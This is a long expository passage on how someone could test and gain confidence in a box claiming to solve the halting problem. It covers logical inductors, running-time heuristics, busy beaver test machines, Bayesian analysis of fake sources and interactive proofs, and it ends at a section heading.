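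2. Every sentence φ has a price on day n, written P_n(φ), between 0 and 1. A share in φ is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 75 cents for "p halts" amounts to a credence of 0.75.
3. *Traders* buy and sell shares at these prices. A trader is a rule that determines each day's orders from the prices so far, including that day's. It is *efficiently computable* if a program can write out its strategy for day n in a time that grows no faster than some polynomial in n, such as n² or n³.
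4. At the end of each day, consider every way of labelling sentences true or false that agrees with the published theorems and with the rules for "and", "or" and "not". Each labelling gives a value for the trader's cash and shares. A trader *exploits* the market if these values, over all days, never fall below some fixed amount but have no upper limit.

A market is a logical inductor if no efficiently computable trader exploits it.

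Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever. A trader who buys one share a day makes 50 cents on each share already bought when the theorem appears on the list, and 50 cents a day after that. The trader never risks more than the cost of the shares bought before the theorem appeared.

Traders can also profit from claims that nobody will ever settle. If "q halts" costs 20 cents and "q never halts" costs 30 cents, a trader can buy ten shares of each for $5 in total. One of the two claims must be true, so the shares are worth $10 on every permitted labelling, even if PA proves neither claim. The market avoids such losses only if the two prices come to add up to $1.

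A trader's orders must also change continuously with the prices. This matters for a sentence that is true if and only if its own price today is below 50 cents. A trader that could buy whenever the price was below 50 cents and sell whenever it was not would trade at every price. A trader whose orders change continuously from buying to selling must have a price in between at which it neither buys nor sells.

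Garrabrant and colleagues prove that logical inductors exist by constructing one. Their algorithm lists all efficiently computable traders by pairing every program with every polynomial and stopping the program if it runs longer than the polynomial allows. It gives each trader a budget, scales down any trade that could overspend it, and combines the traders into one, with a weight of 2^(−k−b) for trader number k with a budget of b dollars. Each day it sets prices at which the combined trader can gain almost nothing. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such prices exist. If any single trader could exploit the market, the combined trader could too, so no trader can.

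### What the prices come to show about halting

Garrabrant and colleagues prove three theorems about halting. They concern sequences of Turing machines and inputs that are efficiently computable, which means that a program can write down the nth machine and its input in a time polynomial in n. The machines themselves may take far longer to run. If the deductive process lists the theorems of PA, and PA is consistent, then:

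- if machine m_n halts on input x_n for every n, P_n("m_n halts on x_n") tends to 1 as n grows;
- if PA proves, for every n, that machine q_n never halts on input y_n, P_n("q_n halts on y_n") tends to 0;
- if q_n does not halt on y_n for any n, whether or not PA proves it, and f is any computable function, P_n("q_n halts on y_n within f(n) steps") tends to 0.

A logical inductor learns patterns of halting and of provable non-halting. It also learns not to expect a machine that never halts to stop within any computable time limit.

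For example, let machine n count up to a tower of n 2s and then stop. The fourth machine counts to 65,536 and the fifth to 2^65,536, which no physical computer could reach. But a program can easily write down the instructions for machine n, so the price of "machine n halts" on day n must approach 1 as n grows, even though day n comes long before machine n could finish.

Suppose the price was below 90 cents on infinitely many of these days. A trader could buy one share on such a day, wait for the deductive process to publish the theorem, collect $1 and repeat. PA proves every true claim that a program halts, so the theorem eventually appears. The trader would never risk more than 90 cents and would make at least 10 cents each time, so its total profit would grow without limit. If the programs provably never halt, the trader sells shares instead.

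The result about time limits works the same way. Running q_n for f(n) steps is a finite calculation, so PA can refute the claim that q_n halts within that time. The number f(n) may be enormous, but a trader only needs to write the claim down, which it can do without calculating f(n).

Learning both kinds of pattern with one set of credences is hard, though learning either kind alone would be easy. A reasoner who gave every halting claim a credence of 1 would be right about every sequence of machines that halt, but wrong about every machine that doesn't. Another reasoner might give "p halts" a credence of 0 until p stops and 1 afterwards. This credence eventually becomes correct for every program, which is not true of a logical inductor's credences. But on day n this reasoner is certain that the nth counting machine will never stop, and will remain certain for longer than the universe has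 existed.

Often there is no obvious pattern. Suppose that 30 per cent of the machines in a sequence halt and PA settles every case, but no efficient way of selecting machines from the sequence, even using the market prices, finds a group with a different long-run rate. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price on day n of "machine n halts" then tends to 0.3. Informally, if nothing the owner can find distinguishes a program from others of its kind, the proportion of them that halt is a reasonable credence that it will halt.

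### When a machine never halts but PA cannot prove it

The program that searches for a contradiction in PA is a harder case. If PA is consistent, the program never halts, but PA cannot prove this. The *non-dogmatism* theorem covers such cases. Let P_∞(φ) be the limit of φ's price as the days go on; this limit always exists. If the theory does not prove φ, then P_∞(φ) < 1, and if it does not prove the negation of φ, then P_∞(φ) > 0. The limiting probability that the search halts is therefore greater than zero.

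The proof uses a trader who starts with $1. The trader buys one share in "the search halts" when the price falls below 50 cents, another when it falls below 25 cents, and so on. If the price tended to zero, the trader would keep buying shares without spending more than $1 in total. PA never refutes the claim, so there is always a permitted labelling on which each share is worth $1. The value of the holdings would therefore have no upper limit, and the trader would exploit the market.

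This is consistent with the theorem about time limits, even though the price of "the search halts within t steps" tends to 0 for any fixed t and the price of "the search halts" does not. The prices differ because PA has *non-standard models*, which satisfy all its axioms but also contain extra, "non-standard" numbers larger than every ordinary number. In some of these models, the search halts after a non-standard number of steps. No theorem of PA rules such models out, so the market always assigns them some probability.

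The limiting price is too high, perhaps much too high, for the owner's question, which is whether the program halts after an ordinary number of steps. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price is at least C · 2^(−κ), where C is a constant and κ is the length of the shortest program that prints the claim that the owner's program halts, but they do not prove that it is small. A logical inductor that used ZFC would give this claim a limiting price of 0, because ZFC proves that PA is consistent. However, its limiting price would still be too high for the claim that a search for a contradiction in ZFC halts.

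A better algorithm would not remove the problem entirely. The philosopher Haim Gaifman proposed, roughly, that a reasoner's credence in a general claim should approach 1 as the reasoner checks more cases without finding an exception. Garrabrant and colleagues cite a proof by Sawin and Demski that no computable process can approximate credences that meet this condition and are also non-dogmatic and, in a weak sense, coherent.

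### What the theorems leave open today

The halting theorems describe long-run behavior along a sequence of machines, but the owner has one machine and a deadline. If someone set every price to zero on day 23 and left all the other days alone, the market would still be a logical inductor, so the definition does not constrain the price of a particular claim on a particular day.

It would help to know how long to wait before trusting the prices. But Garrabrant and colleagues show that there is no general way to calculate this. Suppose that a computable function f gave, for every sentence φ and every margin ε, a day after which the price of φ would stay above 1 − ε if PA proves φ. A computer could then run two searches in parallel:

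- for a PA proof of φ;
- for a margin ε and a day later than f(φ, ε) on which the price of φ is 1 − ε or less.

If PA proves φ, the computer finds a proof and never finds such a day. If PA does not prove φ, non-dogmatism keeps the limiting price below 1, so the computer eventually finds such a day. Either way, it would determine whether PA proves φ, which no program can do for every sentence.

The algorithm is also unusable in practice. Garrabrant and colleagues call its running time "abysmal" and compare the algorithm to the Solomonoff prior, as an ideal to study rather than a program to run. It has no way to select which claims to give more computation to, so it could not concentrate on the one machine the owner cares about.

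### Estimating the odds from running time

A much simpler method uses only how long a program has been running. Calude and Stay introduce it in *Most Programs Stop Quickly or Never Halt* with a toy machine that has eight programs of three bits each. Two stop at step 1, one stops at each of steps 8, 14, 15 and 16, and two never stop. The chance that a randomly chosen program will halt changes with its running time as follows.

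| Steps run so far | Programs still running | How many of these will halt | Chance that a running program will halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 6 | 3/4 |
| 5 | 6 | 4 | 2/3 |
| 8 | 5 | 3 | 3/5 |
| 14 | 4 | 2 | 1/2 |
| 15 | 3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 16 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

No program can compile tables like this for all lengths on a universal computer, since there is no computable limit on how long the slowest halting program will take. Calude and Stay therefore *postulate* a computable probability distribution over running times. For any such distribution, one can calculate a time T beyond which the remaining probability is less than 2^(−k). They take this as a bound on the probability that a program still running at time T will ever halt. For one distribution that they construct, the bound holds whenever

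T > k − ⌊log₂ Υ⌋,

where Υ is a computable number between 0 and 1 that depends on the choice of universal computer, and ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. Suppose that Υ is 0.3. Then log₂ Υ is about −1.74, which rounds down to −2, so T must be greater than k + 2. To get the probability below 1 in 1,024, which is 2^(−10), 13 steps are enough.

This is clearly bad advice for real programs. A program that counts to 100 and stops will still be running after 13 steps. The calculation is correct, but the distribution makes long running times exponentially rare, whatever the length of the program. If a halting program instead runs for more than T steps with probability 1/(1 + log₂ T), the distribution is still computable, but the probability falls below 1 in 1,024 only when T exceeds 2^1,023. The bound therefore depends almost entirely on the postulated distribution.

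It also leaves out how common halting is to begin with. Let h be the credence that a program of this kind halts, before running it, and let S(T) be the probability that a halting program of this kind runs for more than T steps. By Bayes's rule,

P(halts | still running after T steps) = h · S(T) / (h · S(T) + 1 − h).

If h is 1/2 and S(T) is 1/1,024, the result is 1 in 1,025. With the same S(T) but an h of 0.999, as might be the case for software written to finish a task, the result is about 0.49. Calude and Stay cite an estimate by Langdon and Poli that about 1/√N of all N-bit programs halt on one particular machine. For random 100-bit programs, that would make h about 0.1 and the result about 1 in 9,200.

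Calude and Stay support their postulate with an argument about when programs can stop. If an N-bit program stops after t steps, adding a step counter to it produces a short description of t, but most large numbers have no description that short. Calude and Stay prove that an N-bit program still running at step 2^(2N + 2c + 1), where c is a constant no larger than 2, cannot stop at any later time that is algorithmically random. With N = 10 and c = 2, this threshold is 2^25, or about 34 million steps. They also prove that the proportion of times at which such a program can stop shrinks towards zero.

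The argument gives less support than it appears to. There are only 2^N programs of N bits, and each stops at most once, so the possible stopping times must become rare even if all of them halt. A program can still be very likely to stop at one of these rare times.

Calude and Stay are cautious about using the method on open problems. The answer depends on the computer, because someone can design a universal computer that assigns a one-bit code to a favourite program, or one that wastes a vast number of steps on every instruction. They recommend an "honest" choice but give no formal test for honesty. The thresholds also grow exponentially with program length. For the 3,484-bit program that searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture, the threshold is 2^6,973 steps if c is 2. The owner can still reasonably use Bayes's rule, with h and S(T) estimated from programs of a similar kind.

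### A test on ordinary software

Prediction without proof can work well on programs that people write. For *LLMs versus the Halting Problem*, Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2026) asked five large language models (systems trained to predict text and code) whether each of 2,328 C programs stops on every possible input. The programs came from a 2025 software verification competition, and about 66 per cent of them do stop. The best model, GPT-5, had an F1 score of 0.98 for programs that stop and 0.97 for those that may not. (An F1 score combines how often a model's verdicts of one kind are right with how many of the real cases it finds, and 1 is perfect.) For a verdict of non-termination, the model also had to describe an infinite run in a form that a verification tool could check. When GPT-5 gave this verdict correctly, its description passed the check only 41 per cent of the time.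 Scores fell as programs got longer. Changing the names of functions and variables made no difference, which is some evidence that the models had not simply memorised the answers. The models dated from 2024 and 2025, and Sultan and colleagues do not claim that the results prove a general ability to reason about programs. Every program in the test had a known answer, so the scores are little evidence of how well the models would do on programs whose behaviour nobody has been able to establish.

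### Adding the source's answers to the market

Once the box has answered some questions, the owner could feed those answers into a logical inductor as extra data. The following is an inference from the theorems of Garrabrant and colleagues, not a result they state.

The crudest way to use the box's answers is to treat each one as a new axiom. For any sentence ψ, the conditional prices P_n(φ and ψ)/P_n(ψ) form a logical inductor for the original theory plus ψ. This method assumes the box is right. If the box wrongly answered "halts" for the program that searches for a contradiction in PA, the market would become a logical inductor for a consistent theory with a false axiom, and no trader could profit from the mistake.

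Recording only the box's answers is safer. The language gains a new symbol B, where B(i) means "the box reports that program i halts", and the deductive process publishes B(i) or its negation as each answer arrives. PA has no axioms about B, so the market has to learn how B relates to halting. Suppose that the owner works through an efficiently computable list of programs, that PA can settle them all, and that the box is always right. B(n) and "program n halts" then have the same truth value on every labelling consistent with PA and the reports. A general theorem by Garrabrant and colleagues implies that the difference between the two sentences' prices on day n tends to zero. The market thus comes to price a halting claim in line with the box's report, even if checking the claim would take far longer than n days. Garrabrant and colleagues compare a similar case to the mathematician G. H.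 Hardy, who learned to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved results after verifying enough of them.

The theorem requires a computable deductive process. A true oracle's answers can meet this requirement if PA can settle every program on the list, because a computer could produce the same answers by searching for either a finished run or a proof of non-halting, however long that took. If the list also includes programs that PA cannot settle, there may be no computable way to produce the whole infinite list of answers. The owner can still use any finite number of them by joining the reports into one sentence and conditioning on it.

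This approach also gives the oracle hypothesis a positive probability, which the Solomonoff prior does not. "For every i, B(i) if and only if program i halts" is a single sentence consistent with PA, so by non-dogmatism its limiting probability is above zero. The same is true of the rival hypothesis that the box is right about every program except the one that searches for a contradiction in PA. If the box answers "does not halt" for that program, the oracle hypothesis implies that PA is consistent and the rival implies that it is not. An owner who is sure that PA is consistent can then dismiss the rival, but a logical inductor that uses only PA will always give it some probability.

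## Testing the source on machines whose behaviour is known

The most direct way to learn about the box is to type in programs whose behaviour is already known and check the answers. One wrong answer proves that the box is not a halting oracle. A right answer is evidence only against sources that would probably have got that program wrong, so the owner needs different tests for different kinds of fake.

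### Padded programs and the length limit

A length-limited source is the easiest to catch. The owner takes a program that obviously halts and pads it with useless instructions. On a Turing machine with a blank tape, for example, each instruction can move the head one square to the right and switch to a new state, until the machine reaches a state with no instruction and halts. The owner can make this chain as long as they like and know that it halts without running it.

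If the source answers "does not halt" for everything beyond its limit, it will be wrong about any chain longer than that limit. The owner does not know the limit, so the lengths should double from 1 instruction to 2, 4, 8 and so on. After the first wrong answer, the limit must lie between the last two lengths, and the owner can find it by repeatedly halving that gap. A source with a limit of 700,000 instructions passes at 524,288 and fails at 1,048,576, which is the 21st question, and the owner needs another 19 questions to find the exact limit.

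Some sources might answer "halts" beyond their limit instead. To catch these, the owner also needs a chain of each length that ends in an endless loop. A source that guesses beyond its limit will get some of these programs right by luck, but it has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting ten in a row right.

The owner cannot skip the search by asking the box whether the search would ever find an error. The box takes only ordinary programs, and the search is not one because it consults the box at every stage.

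Even a source that only runs each program for a few seconds will pass a test on padded programs, because a chain of a million instructions stops after about a million steps. An owner who wants to rely on the source for a complicated program of 5,000 instructions should test it on other complicated programs of that length.

### Programs that stop after an enormous time

To catch a time-limited source, the owner needs a program that provably halts, but only after more steps than any computer could run. The busy beaver number BB(n) is the longest running time of any halting machine with n states, and these numbers show how short such programs can be. BB(1) to BB(4) are 1, 6, 21 and 107. In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that stops after 47,176,870 steps. Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025) prove in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* that no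 halting five-state machine runs longer. They checked the proof with Coq, a program that verifies formal proofs.

The proof classifies 181,385,789 machines, which is enough to cover all 16.7 trillion possible five-state machines, and the collaboration has published the full list with a verified answer for each. An ordinary program can now pass any test drawn from this list. If it runs each machine for 47,176,870 steps and answers "does not halt" when the machine has not stopped, it will get every answer right. It could also look up the answers in a table, which would need about 23 megabytes at one bit per machine.

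The list can still expose some badly designed sources. One five-state machine, called Skelet #1, settles into a repeating pattern only after more than 5.41 × 10^51 steps. A source that looks for such patterns by running the machine, and answers "halts" if it finds none, will wrongly say that Skelet #1 halts.

Some six-state machines halt only after far more steps than any computer could run. In June 2025 a contributor known as mxdys found one that halts after more than 2↑↑↑5 steps, where 2↑↑↑5 is a tower of 2s whose height is a tower of 65,536 2s. The previous record holder, which mxdys had found days before, runs for more steps than a tower of ten million 10s. According to Quanta Magazine's *Busy Beaver Hunters Reach Numbers That Overwhelm Ordinary Math* (2025), writing out that tower in ordinary type would take a line about 25 miles long. The bbchallenge wiki's *BB(6)* still lists the later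 machine as the record holder. It also counts 608 six-state machines, excluding equivalent ones, that nobody had classified by 30 October 2026, so BB(6) may be larger than the current record.

A time-limited source will be wrong about both of these machines. Aaronson reports in *BusyBeaver(6) is really quite large* that the earlier bound came with a correctness proof in Coq, which makes that machine a particularly reliable test.

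People can know that such machines stop because their behaviour follows a pattern. Shawn Ligocki, a veteran of the search, described the pattern in a comment on Aaronson's post. Each of the recent record holders computes a large number from the previous one, checks its remainder, halts if the remainder has a particular value, and otherwise repeats. The five-state champion roughly multiplies to get the next number, while the six-state champion roughly builds a tower of powers. Software can prove a rule for each round and keep track of the remainders without writing out the numbers.

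An engineer could build the same shortcuts into a fake. The record holders are also famous, so their answers might be in a lookup table. But the owner can get round a table by inventing new programs of this kind. For example, a program might calculate a tower of six 2s, then stop if the result leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 7, and loop forever otherwise. The powers 2, 4, 8 and so on leave remainders of 2, 4 and 1 when divided by 7, and then the pattern repeats. The exponent here is 2^65,536, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3, as every even power of 2 does. The tower therefore leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 7, and the program stops.

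If the owner changes the required remainder from 2 to 3, the program never stops. No physical computer could run either version long enough to see a difference, so a time-limited source gives the same answer for both. The owner can make as many new questions as needed by varying the height of the tower and the divisor, and tossing a coin each time to choose between the two versions. A time-limited source has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting ten of them right. A source that can calculate remainders will get them all right, so passing this test shows that the box does more than run the programs it is asked about, but not that it does anything uncomputable.

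### Famous theorems as halting claims

Friedman wanted questions that no such shortcut could answer. In his 2004 proposal for a computer made of Newtonian particles, Friedman suggested testing it on theorems that mathematicians had found very hard to prove. His examples correspond to these programs:

- a search for a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem, that is, for positive whole numbers a, b and c and an n greater than 2 with aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ, which never halts;
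- a search for a flat map that needs more than four colours, which never halts;
- a search for a number x of at least 2 with no prime between x and 2x, which never halts;
- a search for 26 sporadic simple groups, which halts;
- a search for 27 sporadic simple groups, which never halts.

(Finite simple groups are the basic building blocks of finite symmetries. Most belong to infinite families, and the 26 that do not are called sporadic.)

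Friedman added a condition. The proof that a program halts, or fails to halt, exactly when the theorem is true must not rely on any substantial part of the theorem's own proof. Without this condition, an empty loop could serve as the test program for Fermat's Last Theorem, because the theorem is true and the loop never halts, which makes the two claims trivially equivalent. Anyone can see that an empty loop runs forever, so a correct answer about it would not be evidence that the source is a halting oracle.

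Friedman thought that if the device gave the right answer for every deep theorem that fits into 100 quadruples, people would regard this as overwhelming evidence that it was reliable. His five examples are a weaker test than they seem, because the right answer to four of them is "does not halt". A time-limited source would give that answer for Fermat's Last Theorem after a few seconds without finding a counterexample. Only the search for 26 sporadic groups might expose such a source, because that program has to find the Monster, a group with more than 10^53 elements.

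A fairer test would include more difficult theorems whose programs halt. For example, a formula called the logarithmic integral estimates how many primes there are up to x. The estimate is too high in every case that anyone has calculated directly, but in 1914 J. E. Littlewood proved that it is sometimes too low. A program that searches for the first such x therefore halts, but this x probably has more than 300 digits. A source that ran the program for a while, or extrapolated from the cases it had checked, would wrongly answer "does not halt".

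It is also unclear how many of these programs would fit in the crystal ball of Friedman's later story, which accepts at most 100 quadruples. When Chow asked whether he had worked out the details, Friedman replied that he was claiming nothing and that 100 was his best guess. Later work suggests that the guess was reasonable. Blanchard and colleagues cite a 25-state machine that halts if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is false. At least one of its 50 combinations of state and symbol must make it halt, and each of the others needs at most two quadruples, one to write a symbol and one to move the head, so the whole machine needs at most 98.

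#### Answers stored in advance

In the thread on Friedman's proposal, Ord agreed that hard-won theorems would be a real test if people understood something about how the device worked. If a friend turned up with a black box, it might contain an ordinary computer with the known theorems coded in. Ord thought the owner would need some reason to believe that nobody had rigged the box this way, but that one would not be hard to find.

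One way to get such a reason is to ask the source about machines that nobody has classified yet, write down the answers, and wait for proofs. The six-state machines suit this test because people are still classifying them. The bbchallenge wiki reports that a new method by mxdys settled 113 of the 1,534 machines then remaining on the list. Predictions that such problems will never be solved also have a poor record. In 1990 Allen Brady, who had proved the value of BB(4), predicted that nobody would ever prove that BB(5) is 47,176,870, but it has since been proved.

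But "does not halt" is usually a safe guess for machines like these. Thirteen of the five-state machines needed individual proofs, and all 13 run forever. A six-state machine called Antihydra never halts if and only if a certain conjecture about whole numbers is true. Blanchard and colleagues cite an estimate of about 5 × 10^(−224,394,395) for the chance that it halts, so a box that answered "does not halt" would only be giving the answer everyone already expects. Another six-state machine would be a more useful test, because Blanchard and colleagues estimate that it has a 2/5 chance of halting. Such probability arguments can fail badly. Some have implied that a machine was certain to halt when a proof shows that it does not.

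Chow raised a more basic objection in the thread on Friedman's proposal. He argued that testing a device on claims people can verify gives no grounds for trusting it on a claim that goes beyond any finite check, such as the consistency of set theory with a measurable cardinal. Friedman had already suggested avoiding part of this problem by asking whether such a theory has a contradiction of at most 2^100 bits, rather than whether it is consistent. This amounts to asking whether a program halts within a fixed but enormous number of steps. Chow did not object to this version. From the answer, the owner would learn most of what anyone could want to know in practice about a contradiction in the theory, since nobody could write out a longer one.

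### Answer times and the length of proofs

The time a box takes to answer is also informative. Leitsch and colleagues define a *black box* as a set of triples (x, y, z), where x is an input, y is an output and z is the time the box takes, and every permitted input appears in at least one triple. A *strong hypercomputer* is a black box whose outputs no Turing machine can compute from its inputs. For a *weak hypercomputer*, a Turing machine may be able to compute the outputs, but only much more slowly. More precisely, there is a class of computable time limits, including every polynomial, such that the box always keeps within one of these limits, while any Turing machine that computes the same outputs exceeds each of them on all but finitely many inputs.

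A halting oracle is a strong hypercomputer, but the definition of a hypercomputer also covers some much less useful boxes. A theory-consistent source that answers every halting claim qualifies, and so, almost certainly, does a box that answers each new question with the next entry in an endless list of coin flips. Friedman's crystal ball does not qualify, even if it is always right, because it accepts only finitely many questions. The owner therefore needs to know more than whether the box is a hypercomputer.

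Leitsch and colleagues suggest testing the box on a finite set of problems, some with positive answers and some with negative ones, preferably with a proof of each answer. If the box gets them all right, the testers can also check whether it takes longer on problems with longer proofs. Leitsch and colleagues argue that if it does not, this would indicate that the box behaves differently from a computable proof system, but would still not verify that it is a hypercomputer.

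The published list of five-state machines contains suitable test problems. Many of the machines quickly fall into an obvious loop, but the Coq proof that one of them, Skelet #17, never halts is almost 7,000 lines long. If the box answers immediately for the easy machines and takes a week for Skelet #17, it is probably searching for a proof.

Equal answer times show much less. A lookup table takes about the same time to find any answer. A source that runs every five-state machine for up to 47,176,870 steps takes about as long on Skelet #17 as on an empty loop. A fake can also finish early and delay its answer. The steady timing of an oracle that answers one question an hour, like the one in Dai's story, shows only that its method takes at most an hour per question.

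The argument by which Leitsch and colleagues show that no computable function limits the length of such proofs is short. Take a problem in which a computer can eventually confirm every "yes" but cannot decide every case, such as whether a program halts, and a proof system that proves exactly the true "yes" claims. Suppose that some computable function g gave a limit, so that every provable claim of length n had a proof of at most g(n) symbols. A computer could then decide any claim as follows:

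1. Calculate g(n) for the claim's length n.
2. List every derivation of at most g(n) symbols. There are only finitely many.
3. Answer "yes" if one of them proves the claim, and "no" otherwise.

This would decide an undecidable problem, so g cannot exist. A source that answers by finding proofs must therefore sometimes exceed any computable time limit. A box that always answered within an hour could not be finding a proof of every true halting claim. But for any finite set of problems there is a longest proof, and a fast enough computer might find all the proofs within the hour.

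### How much a passed test should raise credence

Friedman ended his proposal by asking why success on such tests would be such good evidence, which he called a rather deep question. Bayes's rule gives part of the answer, since it shows how the force of a test depends on what else the box might be. Suppose that the owner gives the oracle hypothesis a prior of 0.001 and the remaining 0.999 to length-limited sources. Suppose also that the chance that such a source's cutoff exceeds L is 1/L, and that it always fails a test beyond its cutoff. If the box passes every test up to length L, then

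P(oracle | passed) = 0.001 / (0.001 + 0.999/L).

After tests up to length 1,000, the credence is about 0.5. After tests up to length 1,000,000, it is about 0.999.

Credence in a particular answer can be higher than this. Suppose the box has passed tests on programs up to length 1,000, and the owner wants an answer about a program of length 2,000. If the box is length-limited, a cutoff above 1,000 has a 1/2 probability of also being above 2,000. The owner can therefore be about 0.75 confident that the program is within the box's range.

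A credence of 0.999 seems far too high after tests on padded programs that could take just an afternoon. The calculation reaches it by considering only one kind of fake. If the owner moves 0.1 of the prior from length-limited sources to time-limited ones with generous limits, the time-limited sources will pass every padded test. The credence in a true oracle then can't rise above 0.001/0.101, or about 1 per cent, however long the programs are. The owner can raise it further only by testing programs that run for an enormous time.

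The result also depends on large cutoffs being rare. A prior in the style of Solomonoff gives a cutoff N a weight of about 2^(−K(N)), where K(N) is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints N. Some enormous numbers have short programs, so they get substantial weight. If 2^65,536 gets a weight of 2^(−10) among the length-limited sources, for example, the chance that the cutoff is at least that large never falls below 1/1,024. The credence in a true oracle then cannot exceed about 0.51 until the owner tests a program at least that long, and nobody could ever type one in.

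Let T(L) be the probability under this prior that the cutoff exceeds L. T(L) shrinks more slowly than any computable function that tends to zero. Comparing T(L) with 1/g(L) shows why, where g is any computable function that never decreases and grows without limit.

1. For each k, let N_k be the first number at which g reaches at least 2^k. A short program can find N_k if it is given k, and describing k takes at most about 2 log₂ k bits. So the weight of N_k is at least c/k², for some constant c that does not depend on k.
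2. For any L from N_(k−1) up to just below N_k, the tail T(L) includes the weight of N_k, so it is at least c/k².
3. For the same L, 1/g(L) is at most 2^(−(k−1)), which for large k is far smaller than c/k².

No computer can calculate T exactly, so the last column of the table uses 1/log₂ L as a stand-in. For large enough L, T shrinks more slowly than this. The table again includes only length-limited sources as rivals.

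| Longest test passed | Credence in an oracle if the tail is 1/L | Credence in an oracle if the tail is 1/log₂ L |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.010 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.999 | 0.020 |
| 10^12 | 0.999999999 | 0.038 |

With the slower tail, the credence reaches one half only when the test programs are about 2^999 instructions long. Increasing the length from 1,000 to 1,000,000 instructions raises the credence by only one percentage point.

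Which tail is more reasonable depends on what would cause a cutoff. An ordinary device has limited memory, and a table with a separate entry for each program of up to 300 bits would need more entries than there are atoms in the observable universe. If a limit like this causes the cutoff, enormous cutoffs should be extremely unlikely, even when they are easy to describe. A source that was right about every program of up to 2^65,536 instructions would be about as astonishing as a true oracle, so it seems odd to give it a much higher prior just because its cutoff has a short description. But someone who already believes that the makers can build such sources has little reason to assume that large cutoffs are rare.

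### A fake for every test

No choice of prior can make testing conclusive. Suppose a test procedure always ends and always accepts a true halting oracle. When it tests a true oracle, it asks a finite number of questions and then accepts. Let N be the length of the longest program it asked about. A source that is right about programs up to length N and wrong about every longer one would give the same answers, so the procedure would accept it too. This holds even if the procedure chooses each question based on earlier answers, since the same answers lead to the same questions.

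Choosing questions at random does not help much either. For any small probability, such as one in a million, there is a length N such that the procedure, when testing a true oracle, has less than that chance of asking a question longer than N. A source with a cutoff at N would then be almost certain to pass.

For every fixed test there is a fake that passes it, but the doubling search will eventually catch any length-limited source that fails on padded programs, whatever its limit. If the box is a true oracle, the search goes on forever without ever confirming that the box is not a fake of this kind.

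A common reply is that the same argument applies to an adding machine. A box that adds correctly up to some number of digits and prints nonsense beyond that would pass any test that used only shorter numbers. Nobody refuses to use a calculator for this reason, so the argument alone is not a reason to distrust a halting oracle. It rules out certainty, but a high credence may still be reasonable. With an adding machine, though, someone who doubts a particular sum can always work it out by hand.

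## Making the source prove its answers

Passing tests with known answers is only weak evidence that the box is right about a program nobody understands. For such a program, the owner can ask follow-up questions that the box could not keep answering correctly if its verdict were wrong. In this kind of procedure, called an *interactive proof*, a checker with limited computing time questions a source of unlimited computing power, then accepts or rejects a claim. An honest source can make the checker accept a true claim with high probability, but no source, whatever is inside it, can make the checker accept a false claim with more than some lower probability. The owner therefore doesn't have to list the possible kinds of fake and give each one a prior.

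### Two graphs and a secret coin

*MIP\*=RE* (Ji, Natarajan and colleagues, 2020) introduces the idea with an example about graphs. A graph is a set of points (vertices), some of which are joined by lines (edges). Two graphs are *isomorphic* if relabelling the vertices of one produces the other. A hexagon and a pair of separate triangles both have six vertices and six edges, but they are not isomorphic. Large graphs can be much harder to tell apart, and a graph with 30 vertices has about 2.7 × 10^32 relabellings. A relabelling that turns one graph into the other is a short proof that they are isomorphic. Nobody knows whether there is always a short written proof that two graphs are *not* isomorphic.

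Suppose the owner enters a program that tries every relabelling of a graph G₀, halts if one produces another graph G₁, and otherwise loops forever. The box answers "does not halt", which means the graphs are not isomorphic. The owner can check this as follows.

1. Toss a coin in secret to choose G₀ or G₁.
2. Relabel the chosen graph at random and call the result H.
3. Ask the box which graph H came from. Since the box accepts only halting claims, enter a program that looks for a relabelling that turns G₀ into H, stops if it finds one, and otherwise loops. "Halts" means G₀, and "does not halt" means G₁.
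4. Compare the answer with the coin.

If the graphs are not isomorphic, H matches only one of them, and a true oracle identifies the coin flip correctly every time. If they are isomorphic, H is equally likely to have come from either, so any answer is right with probability 1/2. A cheating source therefore passes all N rounds with probability 2^(−N), which is about one in a million for 20 rounds.

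If the owner starts with credence r in the verdict, and the box is certain to pass when the verdict is right, the credence after N rounds is

r / (r + (1 − r) · 2^(−N)).

Even if r, the credence in the verdict, is only 0.01, 20 successful rounds raise it to about 0.9999. Passing is much weaker evidence that the box is a halting oracle, because anything that can recognise isomorphic graphs would also pass.

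The result of each coin flip must stay hidden from the box. A box that could detect the result would pass every round, and so would a box whose makers had given the owner a rigged random number generator.

### How far a limited checker can go

In *Testing Hypercomputers*, a message to the Foundations of Mathematics list, Taranovsky (2012) asked how much people could confirm in this way if they had devices that seemed to solve the halting problem. He thought that trust in such devices would normally rest on results that look right and on the view that nature is "non-perverse". He then considered how much people could confirm without that view, assuming that all computing outside the devices takes polynomial time in the length of the question. How much they could confirm depends on what else they can assume.

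| What the owner can assume | Problems the owner can check | A halting claim of this kind |
|---|---|---|
| No randomness | NP | Some input of 1,000 bits makes p stop within a million steps |
| Randomness that the sources cannot predict | PSPACE | p never halts on a tape of only 1,000 squares |
| The same randomness, and two sources that cannot communicate | NEXPTIME | Some input of up to 2^1,000 bits makes p stop within 2^1,000 steps |

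If the owner uses no randomness, the source can predict every question and could write out the whole conversation in advance, so the conversation is no more than a written proof. NP is the class of problems whose "yes" answers have written proofs that a computer can check in polynomial time.

The owner can extract such a proof from a box that answers only halting claims. For the example in the table, the owner first asks about a program that tries every 1,000-bit input beginning with 1 and stops if one of them works. The answer gives the first bit of a suitable input. After 1,000 such questions, the owner has the whole input and can run p on it. If the box had said no such input exists, the owner would have nothing to run. As Taranovsky notes, short proofs of "no" answers may not exist in general.

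With unpredictable randomness, the owner can check answers to any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. For example, the owner can check either a yes or a no to whether a program halts on a tape of 1,000 squares, even though the program might run for more than 2^1,000 steps before it stops or repeats a configuration. One source is enough, and having several in secret contact makes no difference. The method cannot check problems outside PSPACE, because a computer with polynomial memory can go through every possible conversation with the owner, one at a time, and find the answers most likely to be accepted. That calculation also shows whether the claim is true, so any problem the owner can check this way must already be in PSPACE.

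#### Questioning two sources separately

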